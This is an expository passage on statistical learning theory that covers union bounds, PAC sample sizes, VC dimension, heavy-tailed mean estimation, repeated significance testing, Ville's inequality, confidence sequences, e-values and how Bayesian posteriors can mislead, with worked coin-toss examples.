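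The union bound lets a learner divide δ among several possible errors. If there are k possible errors and each has a probability of at most δ/k, the chance that any of them occurs is at most δ. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias can be too high or too low. Allowing each error a probability of δ/2 raises the number of tosses needed for an accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 0.05 from 150 to 185. If only one of these errors matters, a learner who wants to be right about all of a thousand coins with probability 95 percent allows each coin a failure probability of 0.00005. That takes 496 tosses per coin, a little over three times the 150 needed for a single coin.

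The union bound matters most when a learner chooses among candidates after seeing their results. In a fictional contest from Wu's lecture slides *Learning Theory*, Facebook receives 20,000 face-recognition programs and tests them all on the same n images. The winner is right on 98 percent of the images, and Facebook must decide whether to use it in place of the current program, which is right 95 percent of the time.

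For one program chosen before a test on n images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability 99 percent, the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by at most √(ln(100)/(2n)). With 10,000 images, an observed rate of 2 percent means a true rate of at most 3.5 percent. But the winning program is the best of 20,000 and may have won partly by luck. Dividing the allowed 1 percent chance of being misled equally among the 20,000 programs raises the limit to 4.7 percent, which is just under 5, so the company can switch. With only 100 images, the limit is 29 percent, so the test can't show whether the true error rate is below 5 percent.

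The count must include every candidate the learner might have chosen, even those it never examined. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, considers someone who picks 10 parameters out of 100 by adding the most promising one at each step. This takes at most about a thousand comparisons, but the data could have led to any of some 17 trillion sets of ten, and the allowed chance of being misled has to cover them all. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so with δ = 0.01, a guarantee for 17 trillion candidates takes less than eight times as much data as a guarantee for one.

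This correction is still needed when some of the data is called a "test set". *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* warns that if a researcher tries a second method because the first did badly on the test set, and then keeps whichever scored better, the winning score is biased too. The researcher must then correct for the number of candidates or get fresh data.

### The guarantee for a finite set of rules

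These tools are enough to prove a PAC guarantee. Let H be a finite set of |H| rules that contains the true one. The learner sees m random examples with their correct answers and adopts any rule in H that fits them all. At least one rule always fits, because the true rule does.

A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so a bad rule gets all m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).

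This holds for a rule named in advance, but the learner picks its rule by looking at the examples. Wu imagines a billion people who each submit a random function. If the answers are yes or no and there are 30 examples, about one of the billion will fit them all by luck, and a learner that looks for a perfect fit will find it. The proof therefore has to limit the chance that *any* bad rule survives. There are at most |H| bad rules, and by the union bound that chance is at most |H| exp(−εm). It is no more than δ if

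m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the examples has an error of at most ε, so the guarantee holds whichever one the learner adopts. For 1,000 rules and ε = 0.05, 231 examples are enough for δ = 0.01, and 415 are enough for δ = 0.000001.

The number of examples grows with 1/ε here because a single mistake eliminates a rule. If no rule in H is perfect, the learner has to compare error rates, and the number of examples required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with 1/ε². With δ = 0.01, the learner needs 2,303 examples to ensure that none of the 1,000 rules has a true error rate more than 0.05 above its observed one.

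The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows that the number of examples needed depends heavily on the choice of H. Suppose each case has 30 yes-or-no features, and the true rule is a list of features that must be present or absent. There are about 206 trillion such rules, yet 752 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If H instead contains every possible rule on 30 features, the formula requires 14.9 billion examples. This guarantee is useless because only 1.07 billion different cases exist.

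A better proof would not give a guarantee for a learner that allows every rule, because examples provide no information about unseen cases if any pattern of answers is possible. Shafer gives a precise version of this result for a finite set of equally likely cases. If the number of examples is at most half the number of cases, then for every learner there is some true rule on which it has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. A learner can generalize because it assumes that H contains the true rule, or one close to it.

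### Infinite sets of rules

Many useful sets of rules are infinite, which makes ln|H| infinite too. For example, the newcomer to Colorado who learns which temperatures count as "nice" has infinitely many intervals to choose from. The failure budget can still work if it is divided among ways of going wrong instead of among individual rules. We can mark off a strip at each end of the true interval that contains a fraction ε/2 of all days. If at least one observed day falls in each strip, the newcomer's interval misses at most a fraction ε of all days. If the whole true interval holds less than ε of all days, the newcomer cannot miss more than that. Each strip stays empty for m days with probability (1 − ε/2)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one stays empty is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ. For ε = 0.05, 212 days are enough to keep this chance below δ = 0.01.

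The general method replaces the number of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases to which the rules in H can give every possible combination of answers. For intervals, d is 2, because for any two temperatures there are intervals that contain both, only one or the other, or neither, but no interval contains the lowest and highest of three temperatures without the middle one. An infinite set of rules can therefore give only a few different combinations of answers on a finite sample, and the union bound has to cover only those combinations.

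According to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that every set of finite VC dimension is learnable by adopting any rule that fits. Their number of examples contained an extra logarithm of 1/ε, which Steve Hanneke removed in 2016 with a more complicated learner. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that a very simple learner does as well. It splits n examples into three equal blocks, finds a rule that fits each block, and answers new cases by majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

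10⁷ × ( d + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

This formula has the best possible form, since an older lower limit matches it except for the constant. But the constant is too large for the formula to be useful in practice. For intervals and δ = 0.01, it gives an error below 100 percent only after 66 million examples.

### When rare outcomes are huge

Hoeffding's inequality requires outcomes with known limits. Insurance claims and financial losses may have none, and the plain average can then be much less reliable. Suppose an outcome is +1,000 or −1,000 with a combined probability of one in a million, and otherwise 0. Its true average is 0 and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1. If each sample contains 1,000 outcomes, about one sample in a thousand will include one of the huge values, which moves the sample's average by 1. If the outcomes were normally distributed with the same average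 and standard deviation, about one sample in a thousand would have an average more than about 0.1 away from 0.

If the learner assumes only that the standard deviation σ is finite, all it has is Chebyshev's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plain average is then within

σ / √(nδ)

of the truth. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that this is essentially the best that anyone can prove for the plain average. Its sample size is proportional to 1/δ, not ln(1/δ). An accuracy of 0.1σ with δ at one in a million takes about 100 million outcomes. The union bound becomes ruinous as well, since dividing the budget among 17 trillion candidates would multiply the sample by 17 trillion.

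A different estimate restores the logarithm. The learner splits the data into k equal blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of the k averages. One huge outcome distorts only its own block's average, so the median barely changes.

The proof combines Chebyshev's inequality with Hoeffding's. Let each block contain m outcomes. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block's average is off by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by that much only if at least half the blocks are. So the blocks act like tosses of a coin that lands on "wrong" at most a quarter of the time, and the median fails only if at least half of them are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, with k tosses and ε = 1/4, limits the chance of that to exp(−k/8). The learner therefore needs 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, and its error is at most

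σ √( 32 ln(1/δ) / n ).

For an accuracy of 0.1σ and a δ of one in a million, 44,400 outcomes (111 blocks of 400) are enough, compared with 100 million. Lugosi and Mendelson also show that, if finite variance is the only assumption, no estimate can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The plain average has a good reputation partly because statisticians have usually judged estimates by their average squared error. Catoni notes that no estimate has a better worst case by that standard. The average's weakness shows only in its rare large errors, which a high-probability guarantee is meant to limit. The weakness also disappears if the distribution is fixed and the sample grows without limit, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long. It can matter in ordinary cases too. In Catoni's experiments with simple mixtures of normal distributions and samples of 100 to 2,000, an estimate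 that reduces the influence of extreme values cut the width of confidence intervals by more than a quarter.

Median-of-means has a large constant, 32. Minsker (2023), in *Efficient median of means estimator*, modifies the method to bring the constant close to the best possible under slightly stronger assumptions. The number of blocks also depends on δ, so a learner who later wants more confidence has to divide the data again and may get a different estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this dependence is unavoidable when finite variance is the only assumption, because no single estimate can then achieve the logarithmic guarantee across a wide range of δ.

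The formula also contains σ, which the learner may not know. The learner can compute the median-of-means estimate without σ, but not its margin of error. Catoni points out that no method can produce an observable confidence interval by assuming only that the variance is finite. The learner has to know or assume something more, such as an upper limit on the variance.

### When outcomes depend on the past

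Hoeffding's proof used independence in only one place, to multiply the averages of the score. A weaker condition does the same work. Consider a running total whose next change is zero on average, given everything that has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Mathematicians call this a martingale. Suppose also that step i always falls within an interval of width wᵢ, fixed in advance, although the interval's position may depend on the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then limits the total S after n steps:

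Pr[ S ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2t² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²) ).

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) proves it by applying step 2 of Hoeffding's argument conditionally. Whatever has happened so far, the next step multiplies the score by at most exp(λ²wᵢ²/8) on average. The average score after n steps is therefore at most the product of these factors, the same bound as for independent steps.

Suppose an opponent watches the tosses and chooses a coin for each one by any rule, as long as the coin's probability of heads is at most 0.4. If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and subtract from each toss its coin's probability of heads, the running total is a martingale with steps of width 1. Heads can make up at least half of n tosses only if this total reaches 0.1n. The chance of this is at most exp(−0.02n), the same bound as for independent tosses of a single coin, so 691 tosses are still enough to bring it down to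 one in a million.

The learner still has to be right about what each outcome will be on average *given the past*. Suppose, for example, that a pollster interviews all five members of 200 randomly chosen households, and members of a household always agree. Each of the 1,000 answers matches the population on average, but the first answer from a household determines the other four. The inequality therefore does not apply to the 1,000 answers taken one by one, but it does apply if the pollster treats each household as one outcome, which makes n 200. With δ = 0.05, the margin of error is then about 10 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 4 for 1,000 independent answers.

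## What if the learner checks its conclusions again and again, without end?

The majority rule's failure probability of about 2 percent at toss 101 applies only to the verdict given at that toss. Many learners keep giving verdicts as they observe more. A company may compare two versions of a web page every morning, and doctors may review a trial each time another patient completes it. At every check, the learner could be misled by chance, and an event that is very unlikely at any one check can become certain if the checks never end.

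Runs of heads are the simplest example. If we divide the tosses of a fair coin into blocks of ten, each block is all heads with probability 1 in 1,024. The chance that none of the first m blocks is all heads is therefore (1023/1024)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The same argument works for a run of any length.

In n tosses, there are about n places where a run of heads could begin. The next k tosses are all heads with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected number of places that begin a run of at least k heads is about n/2ᵏ. This falls to one when k = log₂ n, which is roughly the length of the longest run. For a million tosses, log₂ n is about 20, and the longest run of heads is between 17 and 22 tosses long about 92 percent of the time. For a billion tosses, the longest run is typically only about ten tosses longer.

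The coin with a 0.4 chance of heads takes about 15,900 tosses, on average, to first land heads ten times in a row. A learner that judges the coin by its last ten tosses will therefore almost surely see this misleading streak again and again. A learner that counts every toss is unlikely to be misled by the streak, because by then tails are usually ahead by about 3,000. But even that learner can be misled if it also chooses when to stop.

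### Testing until the result is significant

A significance test rejects a hypothesis when the data would be too surprising if the hypothesis were true. The usual measure of surprise is the p-value, the probability under the hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A learner that tests once, at a sample size it fixed beforehand, and rejects when the p-value is 5 percent or less will reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. If it tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result, it will reject a true hypothesis more often.

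Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Charles Rowe worked out how much more often in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces some of their figures for a true hypothesis and a nominal error rate of 5 percent:

| Tests, one after each observation | Chance of a false rejection, normally distributed outcomes | Chance of a false rejection, fair coin |
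|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The coin's figures are lower because the number of heads must be a whole number. No result can be significant before the sixth toss, and after that the actual chance of error in a single test is usually below 5 percent. The chance of at least one false rejection still rises as testing continues. In 10,000 simulated runs for each sample size, Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) found false rejections in about 26 percent of runs by toss 150.

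A learner that knows how many times it will look at its data can use a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, the union bound would require a threshold of 0.5 percent. McPherson showed in 1974 that 1.07 percent is enough in one such scenario, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The union bound is stricter than necessary here because successive looks share most of their data, so errors tend to occur together.

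Researchers often check their results repeatedly as data come in, without correcting for the repeated checks. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56 percent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. They also discuss a well-known study on the benefits of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. The lead author recalled that the team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and that at the time this "seemed like saving money".

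### Why an ordinary interval eventually fails

If a learner keeps checking its conclusions without end, it is certain to be wrong at some point. Suppose it estimates the average of a stream of independent observations with known standard deviation σ. After n observations, it reports the usual 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96σ/√n to either side of the sample average. Let Zₙ be the error of the sample average divided by σ/√n. The interval misses the true average when Zₙ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which has a probability of about 5 percent for any large n chosen in advance.

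The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924, describes how large Zₙ gets over an infinite sequence. Almost surely, Zₙ exceeds 0.99 × √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often but exceeds 1.01 × √(2 ln ln n) only finitely often, and the same holds for any other factors just below and just above 1. The curve √(2 ln ln n) rises extremely slowly, from 2.3 at a million observations to 2.5 at a billion, and reaches 3 only when n has 40 digits. But it has no upper limit, so Zₙ almost surely exceeds every fixed number at some time, including 1.96. The 95 percent interval will therefore almost surely exclude the truth at some point, and so will a 99.99 percent interval.

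A rough argument makes this plausible. Suppose the learner checks its conclusion after 100 observations, then after 10,000, then after a million, and so on. Earlier observations make up only 1 percent of the data at each new check, so each check is almost independent of the earlier ones and has its own 5 percent chance of failure. Over infinitely many checks, at least one failure is certain. A researcher who wants to reject a true hypothesis can therefore keep collecting data until the test rejects it, which the statistician Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

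The two coins are easier, because their probabilities of heads are a fixed distance apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority rule errs at toss t with probability at most exp(−0.02t), and the sum of these bounds over all t from 346 onward is just under 0.05. So with probability at least 95 percent, a learner that follows the majority will not be wrong at toss 346 or any later toss, however often it checks. For a single verdict, the same inequality required 150 tosses. By contrast, the ordinary interval shrinks exactly as fast as the typical error does, so its chance of failure stays at 5 percent at every look, and the sum of these chances over all looks is infinite.

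### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

The standard remedy comes from gambling. Suppose a gambler doubts that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 and can buy tickets at prices that are fair if it does. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails costs 60 cents. The gambler starts with $1 and, before every toss, spends 60 percent of the money on heads tickets and the rest on tails tickets. Heads then multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 2/3, so the gambler's wealth in dollars always equals the likelihood ratio for a heads probability of 0.6 against one of 0.4. If the probability is in fact 0.4, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

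This wealth is a nonnegative martingale: its next change is zero on average, whatever has happened so far, and it never falls below zero. Any gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has wealth of this kind. The ban on borrowing is essential. With unlimited credit, a gambler could double the stake after every loss and almost surely end up a dollar ahead. Without credit, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, a gambler who starts with $1 is unlikely ever to become rich. If Wₜ is the wealth after t rounds, then

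Pr[ Wₜ ≥ k for some t ] ≤ 1/k.

The proof lets the gambler stop at the first success:

1. Choose a last round n. The gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches k, if that happens by round n.
2. Not betting is also fair, so the average wealth after round n is still 1.
3. A gambler who reached k still has at least k after round n, and any other gambler has at least 0. The average wealth is therefore at least k times the probability of reaching k by round n.
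4. That probability is thus at most 1/k. Since this is true for every n, it is also true without a time limit.

Step 3 applies Markov's inequality to the wealth of a gambler who stops. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's that holds uniformly over time. Ville's inequality still holds if the wealth tends to fall, as it does here when the coin's probability of heads is below 0.4.

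For the two coins, the chance that the likelihood ratio in favor of the wrong coin ever reaches k is at most 1/k. Ten heads at the start give a ratio of about 58 and have a probability of about 1 in 9,500 under the 0.4 coin. The ratio is the same whenever heads lead tails by ten, and the probability that this happens at *some* time is about 1 in 58. Endless checking therefore makes evidence of this strength about 165 times as likely to mislead the learner, but about 57 of every 58 learners will never see it. The inequality is exact in this case because the ratio cannot skip any power of 1.5, and a gambler who never reaches the goal eventually loses almost everything. The next section explains how Ville's inequality also limits how often a Bayesian can become nearly certain of a falsehood.

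### How often strong evidence misleads

*On the Probability of Observing Misleading Statistical Evidence* (2000), by the statistician Richard Royall, studies this kind of error. Royall argued that scientists should measure evidence by likelihood ratios, and he used ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks. For any two hypotheses, the probability of a ratio of 8 in favor of the false one is at most 1/8, or 0.125. For a ratio of 32, it is at most 1/32, or about 0.031.

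No smaller limit holds for every pair of hypotheses. If a fair coin lands heads on its first three tosses, the likelihood ratio in favor of a two-headed coin is exactly 8, and the probability of this is exactly 1/8. For many other pairs the risk is much lower. Royall's main example compares two possible averages of normally distributed observations with a known standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two averages in units of σ/√n. When one of them is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of the other is normally distributed, with average −d²/2 and standard deviation d. The chance that the ratio is at least k is therefore

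Φ( −d/2 − (ln k)/d ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If d is tiny, the data can hardly distinguish the two averages, so a ratio of k in either direction is rare. If d is large, the data nearly always favor the truth. The risk is greatest in between, at d = √(2 ln k), where it equals

Φ( −√(2 ln k) ).

This is about 0.021 for k = 8 and 0.004 for k = 32, several times smaller than the universal limits.

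The smaller limit applies to a sample size fixed in advance, and a learner that keeps checking loses much of this advantage. The 0.4 coin has a 2.1 percent chance of giving a ratio of 8 or more in favor of the 0.6 coin at toss 20, but an 8.8 percent chance of doing so at some point. When each observation carries very little information, the wealth rises to k without overshooting it, and the chance of ever reaching k comes close to the full 12.5 percent. Ramdas and Wang note that Ville's inequality becomes exact in the limiting case of a continuous random path.

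Both limits also assume that the learner chooses the rival hypothesis beforehand. With normal observations, a learner could instead compare the true average with whichever average fits best after seeing the data. The likelihood ratio in favor of this rival is exp(Zₙ²/2). By the law of the iterated logarithm, it almost surely exceeds 8, 32 and every other number eventually. It does not correspond to any gambler's wealth, because nobody can bet after seeing the outcome.

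### Intervals that hold at all times

A gambler who does not know which rival hypothesis to back can divide the first dollar among many of them. Each share grows or shrinks as a separate fair bet, so the total is still a nonnegative martingale and Ville's inequality applies to it. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the division need not reflect anyone's beliefs about which rival is true.

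The method turns tests into intervals. The learner imagines one such gambler for every possible value of the unknown average, each betting against that value. At every time t it keeps the values whose gamblers currently have less than 1/δ dollars. The gambler who bets against the true value reaches 1/δ at some time with probability at most δ. The resulting intervals C₁, C₂, … therefore satisfy

Pr[ the truth is in Cₜ for every t ] ≥ 1 − δ.

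Such a series is a confidence sequence, a concept Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. An ordinary interval guarantees only that, for each t separately, the truth is in Cₜ with probability 1 − δ. A confidence sequence's guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all times at once, however often the learner checks and whenever it stops.

For normal observations with known σ, the gambler can spread the first dollar over the rival averages in the shape of a normal curve. If S is the sum of the deviations from the tested value after t observations, in units of σ, the gambler's wealth is

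√( ρ/(t + ρ) ) × exp( S²/(2(t + ρ)) ),

where ρ is a positive number that determines how widely the money is spread. The best bet in hindsight would have earned exp(S²/(2t)). The square root in front is most of the price for not knowing the best bet in advance. Setting the wealth to 1/δ and solving gives the interval

sample average ± σ √( (1 + ρ/t) × (2 ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + t/ρ)) / t ).

The learner can also get a confidence sequence without martingales by dividing δ among all the times it will look, just as it would divide δ among several possible errors. At each step t, it computes an ordinary interval with a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these probabilities add up to exactly δ over infinitely many steps.

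The table compares the two with an ordinary interval for δ = 0.05. Each number is the distance from the sample average to either end of the interval, in units of σ/√t. The mixture uses ρ = 118, which makes it most efficient at about 1,000 observations.

| Observations | Ordinary interval, valid at one time only | Mixture | δ divided among all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 3.79 | 4.67 |
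| 1,000 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 5.54 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 3.25 | 6.30 |
| 100,000 | 1.96 | 3.57 | 6.98 |

At 1,000 observations, the mixture's interval is 55 percent wider than the ordinary one, so the learner needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. Dividing δ among all steps makes the interval almost three times as wide and requires eight times as much data. This division is wasteful because it treats the looks at steps 1,000 and 1,001 as separate risks, although they share nearly all their data. A learner that looks only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reaches step 1,024 at its eleventh look, so it can give that look a share of δ proportional to 1/11² instead of 1/1,024². Its interval there extends 3.66 units instead of 5.5, but the guarantee covers only the steps at which it looks.

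The law of the iterated logarithm limits such improvements. In units of σ/√t, no confidence sequence for an average can stay narrower than √(2 ln ln t) forever, because Zₜ returns to that curve infinitely often. Darling and Robbins constructed sequences that widen at this rate, up to a constant factor. The mixture with a normal curve widens slightly faster, in proportion to √(ln t), but it is often just as narrow at realistic sample sizes.

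Because all the intervals contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, the learner may keep only the values that lie in every interval so far. If no value is left, either the model is wrong or this is one of the unlucky sequences that δ allows for. A series of ordinary 95 percent intervals can't be used this way, because some are bound to miss the true value even if the model is right.

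### E-values

The gambler's wealth is a useful measure of evidence even for someone who doesn't need an interval or a verdict. An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis covers many distributions, the average must be at most 1 under each. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis. The simplest e-value is the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival hypothesis named in advance. By Markov's inequality, a learner that rejects the hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 will reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time.

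The term "e-value" dates from about 2020, though Ramdas and Wang trace the idea to Ville, Wald and Robbins, among others. Their book extends the idea to a learner that keeps checking. An e-process is a sequence of numbers whose current value is a valid e-value whenever the learner stops, even if the learner had no plan for when to stop. Every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes.

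An example in the book shows how this differs from a p-value. Someone gives a scientist the results of eight tosses: two heads, a tail, then five heads. The scientist wants to know whether the coin is fair or favors heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035, which many journals would count as significant, but if the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078, which they would not. The scientist cannot tell from the data which plan was followed, and there may have been none. The likelihood ratio in favor of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 over a fair one is 2.9 under either plan, and it is a valid e-value in both cases.

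E-values are also easy to combine. Suppose one laboratory obtains an e-value of 5, and this result prompts a second laboratory to run its own experiment, which gives 6. The product, 30, is also an e-value, as if the second laboratory had bet all of the first one's winnings. The second experiment can depend on the first result in this way as long as the second e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before. If the e-values depend on each other in some unknown way, the learner can still combine them by taking their average.

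The learner may reject the hypothesis as soon as an e-process reaches 20, and the rejection stands even if the value later falls. But it may not report the highest value reached as its evidence, because the running maximum is not an e-value. For the two coins, the maximum exceeds k about as often as Ville's inequality allows, and its average is infinite. Ramdas and Wang make a similar criticism of p-values. They argue that the reciprocal of a p-value is the payoff of the best bet someone could have picked in hindsight, so a p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence than an e-value of 100.

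### What these methods assume and what they cost

Ville's inequality requires the bets to be fair, but the outcomes need not be independent. Whatever has happened so far, the next outcome must have the probabilities that the tested hypothesis assigns to it, or ones that do not favor the gambler. The pollster's households violate this condition because their members always agree. A gambler who has heard one member's answer can bet on the others at the population's odds and get rich even if the hypothesis is correct. The normal mixture also requires the learner to know σ or an upper limit on it. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the learner can use σ = ½, by the bound in Hoeffding's proof.

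The learner may stop at any time, but its analysis must include every observation from the beginning, and it must fix each bet before it sees the outcome. Ramdas and Wang give examples of reports that no method can repair from the data alone, such as one that leaves out the first few tails or presents only the best of several batches.

Constant checking can increase or reduce the amount of data a learner needs, depending on how the learner uses the checks. Wald's sequential test tracks the likelihood ratio and stops when it is high or low enough. Ramdas and Wang compare it with a fixed-sample test for deciding whether a coin is fair or has a 0.6 chance of heads, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test rejects the fair coin when the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/20. In 10,000 simulated runs, it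 needed an average of about 138 tosses with the fair coin and 139 with the biased coin. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample under either hypothesis.

The saving depends on the coin being one of the two the learner expects. With a 0.65 coin, the sequential test needed only 76 tosses on average. With a 0.55 coin, which lies between the two hypotheses, the average rose to about 235, and both tests detected the bias only about half the time. These are averages, so a single run can last well beyond 280 tosses.

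A learner with a fixed amount of data and no reason to stop early usually does better with an ordinary fixed-sample test. At toss 280, this test rejects the fair coin if there are at least 154 heads, and it detects the 0.6 coin 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio at 154 heads is only 0.96. If the learner looks once at toss 280 but requires a ratio of 20, it needs 162 heads and detects the 0.6 coin only about 79 percent of the time. Checking after every toss up to 280, and rejecting as soon as the ratio reaches 20, raises this to about 88 percent. The loss comes from the threshold of 20, which is meant to be safe for a learner that never stops checking. E-values do not cause the loss, since Ramdas and Wang show that any test, including the fixed-sample one, is equivalent to comparing some e-value with a threshold.

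## How sure may a Bayesian be of reaching the truth?

Before the first toss, a Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a probability of being true, called the prior. E-values and confidence sequences do not require a prior. After each outcome, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the outcome's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. These updated probabilities are called posteriors. If both coins have a prior of 50 percent, ten heads in a row leave the 0.4 coin with a posterior of 1.7 percent.

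### How far the true hypothesis can fall

Let π be the prior of the true hypothesis, and let η (eta) be some low level, such as 1 percent. Write P for the probability of the data under the true hypothesis, and Q for the data's average probability under all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior of the truth = π × P / Q.

The ratio Q/P starts at 1 and is an average of likelihood ratios against the truth. It is therefore the wealth of a gambler who divides a first dollar among the hypotheses and makes only fair bets. The posterior of the truth is π divided by this wealth, so it can fall to η only if the wealth reaches π/η. By Ville's inequality, which limits how often such a gambler gets rich,

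Pr[ posterior of the truth ≤ η at some time ] ≤ η/π.

With π = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this bound is 2 percent, however long the learner continues. For the two coins, the exact figure is about 0.8 percent, since the wrong side must lead by 12 at some point. A learner that is 99 percent sure of a false hypothesis has at most 1 percent left for the true one, so the chance that it ever becomes that sure of any falsehood is also at most 2 percent. Some of the later safety bounds for irreversible mistakes build on this result.

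The bound applies to the exact hypothesis that generates the data. For a broad hypothesis such as "the coin favors heads", it holds only on average over the coins that the hypothesis covers. A coin that lands heads 50.01 percent of the time behaves almost exactly like a fair one for millions of tosses. For that coin, the chance that the probability assigned to "favors heads" sinks to 1 percent at some point can be far more than 2 percent.

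A tiny prior makes the bound useless at a fixed level. If π is one in a million and η is 0.01, then η/π is 10,000, and the truth's probability starts below η anyway. But whatever π is, the chance that the truth's posterior ever drops to a fiftieth of its prior is at most 2 percent. The main drawback of a tiny prior is that learning takes longer. A learner that gives the 0.4 coin a prior of one in a million will not favor it until tails lead by 35, which takes about 175 tosses on average.

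If π is zero, no data can help, because zero times anything is zero. Suppose the learner is sure that the coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin is actually fair. The lead of heads over tails is then a random walk without drift, which almost surely passes every level in both directions. The learner will become 99.99 percent sure of one value, later 99.99 percent sure of the other, and will keep switching forever.

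A zero prior does less harm when the hypotheses form a continuous range. A learner that spreads its prior evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1 gives probability zero to every exact value, but it can close in on the true one because each small interval around that value has a positive prior. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes the statistician David Freedman's 1963 results on when this happens for independent repetitions of a chance process. If the process has finitely many possible outcomes, the learner almost surely closes in on the truth exactly when its prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough, because for any two hypotheses there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the first but makes the learner ever surer of the second when the first is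 true. Some priors avoid this problem, but the learner has to choose them with care.

### One sequence and the average over sequences

A learner may care more about predicting the next outcome than about identifying the true hypothesis. A Bayesian predicts with Q, the weighted average of all the hypotheses. Regret here means how much worse Q predicts than a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

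The average regret is small because Q gives every sequence at least π times its true probability. The logarithm of P/Q therefore never exceeds ln(1/π), and neither does its average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For yes-or-no predictions over T rounds, Pinsker's inequality then implies at most √(2 ln(1/π)/T) extra mistakes per round on average. With a prior of one in a thousand and 10,000 rounds, this bound is less than 0.04.

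Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, attribute the natural objection to a user: "I'm only predicting one sequence!" A small average regret may not reassure this user, because regret can be negative. A learner with the wrong probabilities sometimes beats the ideal predictor by luck, and these lucky runs can offset bad ones in the average. If half of all runs had a regret of −0.2 per round and the other half +0.2, the average would be zero. Markov's inequality cannot rule this out, because it applies only to nonnegative quantities.

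Frey and colleagues prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Its main term is proportional to √(D/(Tδ)), where D is the divergence between P and Q and T is the number of rounds. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million makes this term a hundred times as large, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as many rounds. They also prove that no general bound based on D can replace 1/√δ with a smaller power of 1/δ. This dependence on δ is much worse than the logarithmic dependence in earlier sections.

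They end their slides by asking whether extra assumptions could bring the logarithm back. One assumption that does is a positive prior probability π for the truth. It keeps ln(P/Q) at or below ln(1/π) on every sequence, not only on average. A gambling argument like Ville's then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most ln(1/π) + 2 ln(1/δ) over all rounds. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality accounts for chance in the individual outcomes. For π = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds together guarantee at most 0.10 extra mistakes per round with δ = 0.01, and at most 0.16 with δ = one in a million.

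### Certain to get there in the end

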